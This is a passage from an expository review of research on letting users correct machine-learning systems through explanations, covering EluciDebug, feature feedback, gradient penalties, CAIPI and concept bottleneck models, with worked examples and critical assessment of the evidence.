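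The evidence for soundness was mixed. The group with the one-feature rule had the second-highest average score, although its explanations were the least sound. But some people in this group realized that the system must use more than this rule. One complained that the explanation kept mentioning loudness, and the three lowest trust ratings came from this group. Kulesza and colleagues argue that people who distrust explanations will stop reading them, which is plausible. The later experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* provides more direct evidence for soundness, because far fewer people worked out the system's rule when many of its explanations were wrong.

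Each group had only four or five people, so the differences between versions could easily be due to chance, and the team presented the study as qualitative. Nobody in the study corrected the recommender. The evidence is more convincing for problems that all the groups shared. Every participant at some point assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though every version included a full list of its inputs. One woman had read the list several times before she asked whether the system used lyrics. People may therefore misunderstand parts of a system even when they are given a complete explanation.

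The participants also ignored some types of explanation. Only two mentioned the system's certainty, once each. They seldom referred to the overview of how the system worked, but half of those who did described the process correctly. EluciDebug therefore includes the information from the overview in the explanation of each message, where people are more likely to see it.

### Whether understanding gives users more control

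An accurate mental model helps people correct a system only if they can use it to change what the system does. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people an internet radio to use at home for several days. Users could rate songs, say that a song was too mellow, or set a station to prefer or avoid certain kinds of music. Everyone spent 15 minutes learning to use the radio, and about half spent another 15 minutes learning how it chose songs. This second group learned, for instance, that the radio classed artists as similar if people described them in similar words, and that unusual words counted for more. Someone who knows this can ask for "Merseybeat" instead of "oldies" and get songs closer to what they want.

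Participants answered six multiple-choice questions about the system. Each answer earned 1 point if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4, so total scores could range from −24 to 24. The group with the extra lesson scored higher on both the first and fifth days. The other group did not understand the radio significantly better after using it, but their average confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7.

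However, the extra lesson did not make people significantly more satisfied with their playlists. People with the best understanding at the end were not significantly more satisfied either. Those whose understanding had improved most were more likely to say that adjusting the radio had been worth the effort, but improvement explained only 7% of the variation in answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction was slightly weaker and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

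Kulesza and colleagues cite this study in their 2015 principles as showing that people control a system better when they understand it better. That claim is stronger than the study's findings. The results depended on how much people's understanding had changed, and the team measured control mostly by asking people how they felt about the outcome. People who enjoyed adjusting the radio may also have learned more from doing it, in which case better understanding was partly a result of successful control.

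The study better supports the claim that explanations need not overwhelm people. The group with the extra lesson did not find the radio significantly more demanding, and 22 of its 30 members became more confident about using computers in general, compared with 16 of 32 in the other group. But a researcher taught the lesson with examples and demonstrations, a gentler introduction than most software provides. Teso and colleagues also point out that people often don't need to know how a system works inside, as long as they know how it responds to what they do.

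### Making corrections easy to give and undo

The principles for corrections rest more on judgement. EluciDebug makes its explanations actionable by showing each word's importance as a bar that users can drag up or down, and they can also delete words or add new ones. Because users edit the explanation itself, they don't have to work out which setting on another screen corresponds to the problem they just saw.

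The argument for letting users correct a system through its explanations is that people ignore explanations when they see no benefit in reading them. In an earlier study that Kulesza and colleagues cite, people who had no direct control over a system took very little interest in its explanations. This supports giving people some control, but not necessarily through the explanation. Users can't edit the word cloud in EluciDebug, and its designers say they don't know whether letting them do so would help.

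A correction tool also has to accept the kinds of reasons people want to give. In the 2010 study, students asked to explain their corrections often mentioned phrases and what came before a passage. One said that "why does" was a key phrase, but a program that treats each word separately cannot use that correction. *Power to the People*, a review of case studies by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), also found that people want to give a learning system more information than the right label.

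Users can also make a system worse, as some did in two earlier studies that Kulesza and colleagues cite. EluciDebug therefore has unlimited undo. Drawing on research on teaching, the researchers hope this will encourage users to experiment and so learn how the program works. Users will only undo harm they notice, so the program also needs to show them what each change did.

EluciDebug shows this with small green and red arrows, which mark numbers that have gone up or down after each action. Pointing at an arrow brings up a note such as "Confidence increased by 9%". Messages that have moved to a different folder get a grey background. If Alice raises the importance of "hockey" and a message about a charity hockey match, which belonged in "project", turns grey, she can see at once that her correction has caused a new error. The evidence for this principle is limited. In the music study, participants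 said they would pay attention to explanations only if this gave them more control over the recommendations, but they might not do so in practice.

### What it means to honour feedback

Following a user's correction is harder than it sounds, because later evidence can bury it. The 1 that EluciDebug's classifier adds to each word's total is an imaginary count, and the user's feedback works by raising it. With *F* for a word's real count in a folder and *p* for its imaginary one, the estimate becomes

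(*p* + *F*) / (sum of all *p* + sum of all *F*).

Suppose the "sports" folder contains 100 words, 4 of which are "hockey", and there are 100 different words overall. The estimate for "hockey" is (1 + 4)/(100 + 100) = 2.5%. Alice drags the bar up, which raises the imaginary count for "hockey" to 21 and the estimate to 25/220, or 11.4%. Later the folder grows to 10,000 words, 400 of them "hockey". If the imaginary count stayed at 21, the estimate would fall to 421/10,120, or 4.2%, hardly more than the 4.0% it would have been without her change.

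The designers solved this by making the imaginary counts grow in proportion to the real ones. When the real count for "hockey" goes from 4 to 400, the imaginary count goes from 21 to 2,100, and the estimate stays at 11.4%. Alice's correction has the same effect however many messages she files. This design favours the user's judgement over the data, which is sometimes the wrong choice. If Alice was wrong about "hockey", even thousands of messages that contradict her will not correct the mistake. She would have to notice it and lower the bar herself.

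The principle of always honouring feedback draws on research into the Nest, a thermostat that bases its heating and cooling schedule on the changes people make. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 American households, ten of which also kept diaries. One participant called the thermostat "arrogant" for changing a temperature set for the night. Another switched off the feature that detects when nobody is home because it had wrongly treated the house as empty. He regretted this when the air conditioning later ran all day in an empty house, but he left the feature off because he expected it to go wrong again.

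Kulesza and colleagues conclude that people stop giving feedback to a system that seems to ignore it. The interviews with thermostat users support this only in part. Many participants kept checking and correcting their schedules, and one erased his, then made only about three changes a day so that the thermostat would learn a sensible pattern. But most of the people in charge of the thermostats were men with a strong interest in technology, and others might have given up sooner.

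A system that always acts on feedback can still do the wrong thing if it misinterprets that feedback. One man turned his thermostat down for his pregnant daughter when she visited, and the thermostat treated this as a lasting preference. He complained that he couldn't train it to make different assumptions, and he was thinking of removing it. Alice has the same problem when she moves Bob's message to "sports", because the action doesn't show how widely she means it to apply.

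Yang and Newman suggest letting people mark a change as an exception, so that the thermostat applies it once and doesn't learn from it. They admit that people may not know at the time whether a change is an exception, and that it isn't clear when to ask them afterwards. Undoing the change later can have side effects. One participant deleted all the temporary settings his thermostat had learned, after which it stopped learning. He never found out why and assumed it was his fault.

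Yang and Newman's other main suggestion is to explain the system a little at a time, during things people already do, rather than aim for a complete explanation. People rarely wanted to understand the thermostat until something went wrong, so they were unlikely to read a full account of how it worked. When someone turns the temperature down, for example, the display might show that the thermostat will do the same tomorrow. This leaves out most of how the thermostat works, but it comes in time for the user to say that she meant the change only for tonight.

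Designers cannot easily foresee which of these moments will matter without consulting users. Amershi and colleagues argue that designers should involve users at every stage, from early exploration to the final details of the interface. The seven principles describe what a finished system should do, but designers need users who have visitors and irregular working hours to show them that "always honour feedback" needs an exception for an unusual night.

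## Experiments in which users correct a learning system

A trial compared EluciDebug, the email prototype, with a black-box version of the same program. People who could see and edit the program's reasons ended up with better classifiers than people who could only label messages. But the trial can't show whether the difference came from seeing the reasons or from being able to edit them. When the researchers reanalysed the data with a much longer list of words, the black-box group had the better classifiers.

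### How a correction enters the formula

EluciDebug sorts messages with a naive Bayes classifier. For each folder, the classifier starts with the folder's share of all filed messages. It multiplies this by the probability of each of the new message's words in that folder, once for every time the word occurs, and chooses the folder with the highest result. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent, so finding "puck" in a hockey message doesn't make "goalie" any more likely.

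The user's adjustments change each word's probability, which is (*p* + *F*) / (sum of all *p* + sum of all *F*), where *F* is the word's real count in the folder and *p* is its imaginary count.

Suppose the classifier uses 10 words that together occur 40 times in the hockey folder, and one of those occurrences is "goalie". Every *p* starts at 1, so the probability of "goalie" is (1 + 1)/(10 + 40) = 0.04. A user who knows that baseball has no goalies drags the word's bar up until its *p* is 6. The sum of all *p* rises to 15, and the probability becomes (6 + 1)/(15 + 40), or about 0.13.

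This makes "goalie" about 3.2 times as strong a sign of hockey as before, but it also lowers the other nine words' probabilities in the hockey folder by one eleventh, because the denominator grows from 50 to 55. If a message contains "goalie" and five of the other words, its odds of being about hockey only double, since 3.18 × (10/11)⁵ ≈ 2. If it contains those five words but not "goalie", its odds fall by 38%. A user can therefore be right about one word and still push other hockey messages towards the baseball folder.

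Labels raise *F* instead. To have the same effect on "goalie" as raising *p* by 5, the user would have to find and label five hockey messages in which "goalie" was the only word on the classifier's list. If the messages contained other words on the list, those words would gain too, as "Bob" did when Alice moved his message.

Feature feedback is this direct only because each word has its own number in the formula. A neural network has no single number for "goalie", so one way to correct it through its explanations is to change its training objective.

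### The EluciDebug trial

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Forty used the full prototype. The other 37, the control group, used a version without explanations or feature feedback, so they could correct the program only by labelling messages.

Both groups had to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball, two topics that share words such as "player" and "team". The program started with five labelled messages on each topic and 1,185 unlabelled ones. A short tutorial showed participants how to use the program but not how it made predictions. They then had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible.

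The team measured the result with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (*P*), the share of messages the program put in a folder that belong there, with recall (*R*), the share of messages belonging in the folder that the program put there. The formula is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a program must do well on both to score well.

| Group average | Labels only | Full prototype |
|---|---|---|
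| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Message views | 296 | 151 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | not possible | 61 |
| Final F1 score | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Improvement in F1 per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

These differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. People with the full prototype removed an average of 7.4 of the program's 10 starting words and added about 34 of their own. They rated their version 4.8 out of 6 for helpfulness, compared with 4.3 in the control group, and there was no evidence that they found the task more demanding.

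Each action by participants with the full prototype improved the classifier about twice as much as an action by the control group. But they took only about 108 actions in half an hour, compared with 182 in the control group. For users with limited time, the final scores are the fairer comparison, and these were 0.08 higher with the full prototype.

The result for understanding needs more caution, because the full-prototype group's higher score partly reflects a list of important words that only this group could consult during the test. Participants read three short messages about swimming and tennis and imagined that the program had learned only from these. They then predicted which topic it would assign to each of 12 new messages and explained why, and the team graded only the explanations. Most of the difference between the groups came from words with no obvious link to either topic, where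 the full-prototype group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the control group 2.8.

Both groups did badly on questions about folder size. The full-prototype group averaged 1.8 out of 8 and the control group 0.6, and most people in each group got none right. EluciDebug shows folder sizes in its explanation of every message, so people can overlook part of an explanation even after working with it for half an hour.

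People who understood the program better also tended to have better classifiers, with a rank correlation of 0.28 across all 77 participants. This weakly supports the argument from mental models, because the full-prototype group did better on both measures, which would produce a correlation even if understanding made no difference within either group.

### When more labels win

After the trial, the team retrained every participant's classifier on the messages that person had labelled, this time using all the words in them. The control group's average F1 score rose to 0.94, while the full-prototype group's was 0.87.

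The control group's score rose from 0.77 to 0.94 with the same labels, so the short word list had limited its classifiers' performance. The limit keeps EluciDebug's explanations readable, but the control group saw no explanations and so did not benefit from it. Its program always used 10 words, while participants with the full prototype finished with about 36 on average. The trial therefore compared EluciDebug with a weaker black box than a designer would normally build.

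The reanalysis ignored all the changes the full-prototype group had made to the word list and used only their 47 labels, yet the resulting classifiers did about as well as the ones the group had built during the trial, which scored 0.85. This suggests that much of the benefit of editing words came from making up for the short list.

In defence of their approach, Kulesza and colleagues point out that the control group needed almost four times as many labels to do better. The control group was also never ahead when the team compared the groups after equal numbers of actions, even with all the words included. That comparison avoids a bias in average gain per action, which can favour people who do less because early labels usually teach a classifier more than later ones. The team concludes that people with the full prototype usually chose more useful messages to label.

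Which approach works better therefore depends on how many examples a user has and how quickly she can label them. Alice has only a few hockey messages from Bob, so she may do better to name the word. Someone with a thousand messages that take a few seconds each may do better to label them, which doesn't require seeing the program's reasons. Ideally, users would do both, but having a word list seems to discourage labelling. Three people with the full prototype labelled no messages, while everyone in the control group labelled at least 56.

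### Seeing reasons and stating them

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied explanations and feedback separately, again with messages about hockey and baseball. They ran two experiments with 180 online participants each. Half the participants saw the three words that most influenced each prediction. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third labelled each message, and a third named three words that should count and the topic they indicated.

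Each participant reviewed 20 messages. The classifier's accuracy was 76.5% in the first experiment and 94.4% in the second. The researchers applied each person's feedback only after the study, then tested the new classifier.

| Accuracy | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After labels | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| After words | 86.2% | 95.8% |

People's corrections improved the classifier, but whether they had seen explanations changed these results by less than 0.2 percentage points. Naming words helped more than labelling, though the comparison is a little uneven because each person gave about 60 words but only 20 labels. The researchers also chose how much each word counted, raising its weight by 20% for the topic the person chose and lowering it by 20% for the other.

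The explanations may even have led people to repeat what the classifier already used. When people had seen the weaker classifier's top three words, 28% of the words they named were among those three, compared with 21% when they had not. For the stronger classifier, the figures were 52% and 40%.

This is the most direct evidence against the claim that seeing a system's reasons helps people correct it, but it tests only part of that claim. The explanations showed only three words per message, and with the weaker classifier these could include words that pointed to the other topic. More importantly, unlike EluciDebug's users, participants never saw what their corrections did, so they could not adjust them and try again.

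An earlier experiment gives some evidence about the value of seeing the effects. In 2010, Kulesza and colleagues followed their paper-based study of nine students with a trial of a working program that labelled passages in transcripts. All 74 participants saw some of the program's reasons and could tell it which words or phrases should count. One version added more about the program's reasoning, such as words whose absence had affected a prediction. Another added information about its output, namely its confidence in each label and how often it used each label compared with the user. A third added both, and a fourth added neither.

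The team compared each person's classifier with one that used only that person's labels. In the version with extra information about output, people's stated reasons improved the F1 score by an average of 18%. In the other three versions, the reasons made no significant difference. This suggests that people correct a system better when they can see how it is performing, and that more detail about its reasoning doesn't necessarily help.

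However, the evidence is not strong. The version with both kinds of information included everything in the successful version, yet it brought no significant improvement. It may have overwhelmed people, as the team suspects, or the other version's success may have been partly luck. Only one of the four comparisons was significant, and results in the successful version ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. Every version showed some reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without any.

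Seeing the program's certainty also had side effects. One participant said the chart helped them decide when they were unsure, and another felt obliged to agree with the program. A person who gives in to a confident but wrong prediction adds a wrong label to the data the program learns from.

### Corrections that make a system worse

Some corrections fail because of how the program uses them. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) describe a study in which 13 students reviewed printed emails that a program had sorted into four folders. The emails came from an employee of Enron, an energy company. The students saw three kinds of explanation and could write any correction on the printouts. Of their 331 comments and suggestions, 53% were about using different words and 12% were about giving words more or less weight. Others were harder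 for a simple classifier to use, such as a suggestion to give a message special importance because the company's chairman had sent it.

The team then used the suggestions about words and weights in two ways. The first turned them into constraints on a naive Bayes classifier. If a student said that a word was important, for example, the classifier had to give it a positive weight for that folder. On 371 new messages, this made the classifier about 5 percentage points less accurate, on average, than one that used only the folders the students had chosen. (This figure is for suggestions the students made after seeing lists of keywords. For those they made after seeing a similar message, the loss was about 3 points.)

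Some of the students' words, such as "enron" for the folder of Enron news, were useless because the classifier had already learned them. Other constraints made the classifier's weights for the rest of its words worse.

The second method used the students' words to find more training examples rather than to change the classifier's weights. The program looked for unsorted messages that contained a student's words for a folder, took account of how confident the ordinary classifier was, and added the best matches to the training data. When suggestions were based on keywords, this method was more accurate than using labels alone for 11 of 13 students. It helped most where the classifier had performed worst. When suggestions were based on similar messages, it helped 7 of 12 students, which could easily be chance.

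The same reasons from the same people therefore made the classifier worse under one method and better under another. A correction that backfires doesn't prove that the user misunderstood the system or was wrong about the message. The feedback came from only 11 messages and the final test used two folders, so the experiment was too small to show which method is better in general.

The students also made mistakes. They disagreed with the program on 28% of the messages, and in roughly a fifth of those cases they chose a different folder from the one the employee had used. Some complaints applied to the explanation rather than the classifier. One student objected that "points" was the only keyword linking two messages, but the classifier had used all the words and the explanation had left most of them out. Rudin's argument about explained black boxes implies that a program acting on this complaint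 would change the classifier when the fault was in the explanation.

Even when the explanation is accurate, people may not know what to change. In *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (2011), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues watched 11 pairs of people correct another email sorter for 40 minutes. Participants were paired so that they would talk through their decisions. They could ask why a message was going to a folder, see how important each word was and drag bars to change that importance.

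On average, a pair ran into difficulty 29 times but filed only 16 messages. In 40% of cases, the difficulty was deciding which word or message to work on. The classifier used about 6,000 words, many of which fitted more than one folder. One pair trying to identify messages about job applications considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist", and found an objection to each. Another 28% of cases were about how a change would affect other messages, or why it had moved some and not others. Difficulties were as common at the end of the session as at the start, so practice didn't seem to help much.

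Participants most often wanted to know how to fix the program: which words to adjust, by how much, and what would happen if they did. This accounted for 42% of the information they asked for, more than questions about the program's current reasoning. An explanation that correctly shows that "please" counts towards the wrong folder may identify the cause of an error, but it doesn't tell the user which change would fix the error without causing others.

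Sometimes a correct change caused new errors. When participants concentrated on one folder, it soon held many more messages than the rest. The classifier then had plenty of examples for that folder but only a few for the others, so it moved almost everything into the large one. Adjusting a word to get a message out of the large folder could make this worse, because it tied the small folder even more closely to its few examples. A few changes sometimes moved dozens of messages to the wrong folder.

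EluciDebug's short word list and its markers for changed predictions address the two most common difficulties, but the reanalysis of the trial showed that the short list reduces accuracy.

### Trust and expectations after feedback

After correcting a system, a user needs to judge whether the correction worked. In the experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues, 82% of people who had given feedback to the weaker classifier expected it to get a message right that it had previously got wrong. So did 53% of those who had given no feedback, though the classifier had nothing new to learn from. Some of these people thought that it would learn from its own mistakes, a belief that gives users less reason to correct a system or to check it afterwards.

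Giving feedback also made people trust the weaker classifier more, although the classifier did not change during the session. Explanations lowered trust in it and made people more frustrated. Since this classifier was wrong about a quarter of the time, lower trust may have been appropriate. With the stronger classifier, neither explanations nor feedback had a clear effect on trust by itself, but people who had to name important words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who neither named words nor saw explanations.

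*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports a controlled experiment with a simulated system for detecting objects in images. Participants who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not its accuracy had improved in response. Smith-Renner and colleagues also found that people who had named words for the weaker classifier thought it less accurate than people who had given no feedback did. Perhaps correcting a system makes its mistakes more memorable.

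If users think a system is getting worse when it is improving, they may stop correcting it or undo changes that helped. In that case, testing the system on messages with known answers is a better way to check a correction than relying on their impressions.

The effect of feedback on trust also seems to depend on how subjective the task is, as Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. It is usually clear whether a message is about hockey or baseball, but which folder it belongs in may be a matter of preference. Participants in the 2011 study were filing strangers' email and could reasonably disagree with the original owners. Kulesza and colleagues therefore had no objective way to measure whether the corrections had worked and instead asked participants to rate their success. The median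 rating was 3 out of 5.

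## Benchmark tests of correcting a model through its explanations

Unlike EluciDebug, a neural network has no word list for a user to edit. To act on a user's objection, researchers can penalise the network during training for relying on features she has marked, add training examples where those features don't help, or build the network to first predict named concepts, which she can overwrite. All three methods improve models on benchmark tests, sometimes by a lot. But in most of these tests, the researchers supplied the right correction themselves.

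### Penalising the wrong reasons

Training adjusts a network's weights to minimize the loss, a number that normally measures mainly how wrong the network's answers are. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) added a term to the loss that penalizes the network for relying on the wrong reasons.

They judge a network's reasons by its input gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one feature changed slightly. If making a corner pixel a little lighter would change the prediction a lot, the network relies on that pixel. The user marks the features that should not matter, and the loss for one training example becomes

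−Σₖ *y*ₖ log *ŷ*ₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (*A*ⱼ × ∂(Σₖ log *ŷ*ₖ)/∂*x*ⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ *θ*ᵢ²

In the first term, *y*ₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and *ŷ*ₖ is the probability the network gives to class *k*. The term is small when the network gives the right class a high probability. In the second term, *A*ⱼ is 1 if the user has marked feature *j* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked features add nothing. The fraction measures how sensitive the log probabilities are to that feature, and squaring it makes sensitivity in either direction count. The third term keeps the weights *θ*ᵢ small, a standard precaution against fitting chance patterns. λ₁ and λ₂ scale the second and third terms. For a whole dataset, the first two terms are summed over all the examples.

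In the simplest case, with two classes and one weight *w* per feature, the sensitivity is *w*(1 − 2*p*), where *p* is the probability of the first class. If the first class is right and *p* is 0.9, the first term is 0.105. If a marked feature has a weight of 0.5 and λ₁ is 1,000, the penalty is 1,000 × (0.5 × −0.8)² = 160. With a weight of 0.01, it would be only 0.064. Training therefore pushes the weight almost to zero, and the network's confident predictions have to depend on other features.

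The main test used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on digits without squares.

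The network was nearly perfect on its training data, and testing it on new images with the same squares would not have exposed the problem either. This also makes λ₁ hard to choose. Developers usually pick the setting that gives the best accuracy on held-out images, but if those images contain the same spurious signal, the developers may choose a network that uses it. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. If λ₁ is much too high, the network does no better than guessing.

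Another test, on tiny coloured images, suggests how many images need marking. Two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row, always gave the same answer, and networks consistently learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made them learn the other rule, but this took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data. Fifty were enough if every batch of training images included some of them. Since both rules were correct, the networks switched only because of the marks, and mistaken marks could presumably make them learn a bad rule in the same way.

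Marking is also harder when single features mean little to a person, as with pixels. Ross and colleagues therefore tried a version without marks. They trained a network, then trained another with a penalty for relying on the features the first had used most. They repeated this to get several networks that made decisions for different reasons, so that an expert could choose among them. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition restored accuracy. However, no expert took part in the test, and some of the last networks had started using the squares again.

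### Turning an objection into new examples

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduced CAIPI, a method that changes a model's training data rather than its loss function, so it works with many kinds of classifier. CAIPI picks an unlabelled example, typically one with an uncertain prediction, and shows the user the model's prediction with a feature attribution as the explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label. If only the explanation is wrong, the user marks the features that should not have affected the prediction. CAIPI then adds copies of the example to the training data, with the same label but random or alternative values for the marked features, and retrains the model.

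Suppose a network correctly puts Bob's hockey message in the "sports" folder, but the explanation gives "Bob" as the main reason. Alice can't fix this by relabelling the message, because its label is already correct. Instead, she marks "Bob" as irrelevant, and CAIPI adds copies of the message with the sender changed to Carol, Deepak or Erin, all still labelled "sports". Training on these copies weakens the link between "Bob" and "sports".

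Teso and Kersting tested this on photographs of clothing with the same kind of misleading grey squares. Without corrections, a network got 48% of the test images right. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised this to 82%. The gradient penalty reached 85%, and CAIPI passed that with more copies of each image. But they corrected every training image, far more than a person could mark by hand.

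CAIPI also depends on accurate explanations. It used LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one example. Because LIME uses random samples, its explanation of the same prediction can vary between runs, so the team ran it ten times and kept the features that appeared most often. LIME can also miss features that the classifier relies on. Ross and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of flower and tumour measurements, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. Yet the only feature LIME identified as important was a tumour measurement. A user who relied on that explanation would have corrected the wrong thing, as Rudin's argument about explained black boxes predicts.

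People took part only in a questionnaire about trust, in which 17 students watched a system learn to classify small images over five rounds. Its predictions were the same in every version, but the explanations differed. When the explanations settled on the right rule, 65% of the students believed the system had learned it, compared with 35% when they saw no explanations and 12% when the explanations never settled. Explanations might therefore help people check whether a correction has worked, though these students made no corrections.

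Researchers have since developed several other penalties, including one that encourages a network to use the features a person considers relevant. Teso and colleagues report a comparison of such methods in which none was best on every test.

### Overwriting a wrong concept

Highlighted pixels can be ambiguous even when the explanation is sound. Teso and colleagues point out that if an explanation highlights a red sports car, the user can't tell whether the model relied on the object being a car, a sports car or red. A *concept bottleneck model* avoids this by first predicting concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur", and then predicting the answer from those concepts alone. The first stage is usually a black box, but the user can see the predicted concepts and overwrite any that are wrong, and the model then recalculates its answer.

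For example, a model might assess knee x-rays using three concepts. It gives each concept a value from 0 to 1, multiplies each value by a fixed weight, and predicts severe arthritis if the products total 3 or more. A radiologist notices that the model has scored a flaw in the image as a bone spur, so she changes that value from 0.9 to 0.

| Concept | Weight | Model's value | Points before | Points after |
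|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spur | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Narrowed joint space | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Calcification | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 4.4, severe | 1.7, not severe |

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested such models on about 36,000 knee x-rays, using ten concepts, and about 12,000 bird photographs, using 112 concepts. The models were about as accurate as black boxes on the x-rays. On the bird photographs, the best of them named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for a black box. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

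A program made these corrections by looking up the right values in the dataset. For the bird task, this made the corrections unrealistically helpful, because the researchers had given every bird of a species the same attributes. The values therefore described the species the model was trying to identify, rather than the individual bird. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic and say that only more careful studies with people could establish whether a radiologist and a model together would do better than either alone.

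*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a newer test on bird photographs and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers raised the model's values for concepts that were present in each image. As a control, they shuffled the labels among the model's concepts but raised the same number of values per image. They concluded that the benefit depended on raising the right concepts. Here too, the corrections came from existing labels.

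### When a concept carries hidden information

One of the x-ray models that Koh and colleagues tested became slightly less accurate when they replaced its predicted concept values with the true ones. They had trained it with much more emphasis on the final answer than on the concepts, so its values did not match the concepts' names very well.

*Concept leakage* occurs when the value a model gives a concept contains information beyond what the concept's name describes. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the answer, in which the model's value for a concept contains more information about the answer than the true concept would. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male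 and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

Suppose severe arthritis also depends on hardened bone, which isn't among the knee model's three concepts. To get more answers right, the network might learn to give calcification a value of 0.1 when the bone is normal and 0.4 when it is hardened. A reader would take both values to mean "probably no calcification". A patient with hardened bone gets 0.2 for bone spur, 0.3 for narrowing and 0.4 for calcification. The total is 0.6 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 3.8, so the model correctly predicts severe arthritis. The radiologist sees no calcification and changes 0.4 to 0. She is right about the concept, but her change lowers the total to 1.8 and makes the prediction wrong.

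Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower a model's accuracy. One sign, according to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is that a model performs better than the true concepts alone would allow. Making every concept a yes or no would stop the network from using values such as 0.1 and 0.4 as signals, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some leakage can remain even then.

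Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" must get that information some other way or make more mistakes. He considers leakage harmless if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and information about each listed concept stays with that concept. He encourages this by training the model to answer correctly when all its concepts are replaced with their true values.

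These conditions are not enough, as Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts *S* as

*η*(*S*) = *R*(*S*) − *R*(∅),

where *R*(*S*) is the average loss after the correction and *R*(∅) is the average loss without any correction. They show that the harm can be as large as you like even if the second condition holds exactly and the first very nearly does.

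Verghese and colleagues also point out that some models have hundreds of concepts, so a user will usually correct only a few. Such partial correction can cause errors even without leakage. Suppose a patient has a bone spur but no narrowing or calcification, so the true total is 3 and the arthritis is severe. The model gives 0.2 for bone spur, 0.7 for narrowing and 0 for calcification. Its total is 3.4, so the two mistakes cancel out and the answer is right. If the radiologist corrects only the narrowing, the total falls to 0.6 and the answer becomes wrong. If she also corrects the bone spur, the answer is right again.

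In their experiments, corrections did more harm when the list of concepts was less complete. Training a model to do well with every concept corrected did not reliably prevent harm when only some were corrected. The team therefore added a training penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. Using both kinds of training substantially reduced the harm from partial corrections, and the models remained about as accurate.

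### Removing a concept and retraining

Overwriting a concept fixes only one case, so the model may make the same mistake on the next x-ray. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) let users delete a concept from the model. For example, a user who finds that a bird classifier relies on "beach" can remove that concept.

Deleting concepts often fails on its own, because the remaining concepts may carry the same information, or because the model may have relied so much on the deleted ones that the rest give it little basis for a prediction. Ordinary retraining doesn't solve this, because the training photographs still contain the spurious signal. For example, one model had used "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake" to recognise waterbirds. After users deleted such concepts and the researchers retrained the model, it used "water" instead.

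The researchers' method, CBDebug, also changes the training data. It first uses the model's scores for the deleted concepts to estimate how strongly each appears in each photograph. It then gives more weight to photographs with unusual combinations of bird and background. To set the weights, it shuffles the labels and trains a second classifier to tell real pairs of label and background from shuffled ones. If this classifier gives a pair a probability *q* of being shuffled, the photograph's weight is *q*/(1 − *q*). Finally, CBDebug mixes images of the deleted concepts into photographs with low weights, for instance by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water.

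The Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training photographs. Of its 1,113 waterbirds, only 56 have a land background. If bird type and background were unrelated, about 825 would have one, so each of the 56 would need a weight of about 15 to remove the connection. In one participant's session, these 56 photographs had an average weight of 7.1 and waterbirds on water averaged 0.6, which reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

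The table shows accuracy in the group where each model does worst, such as waterbirds on land. One type of model uses image patches as concepts and the other uses words. The second dataset, MetaShift, contains images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors.

| Concepts and dataset | Original model | Deletion only | Deletion and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
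| Patches, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
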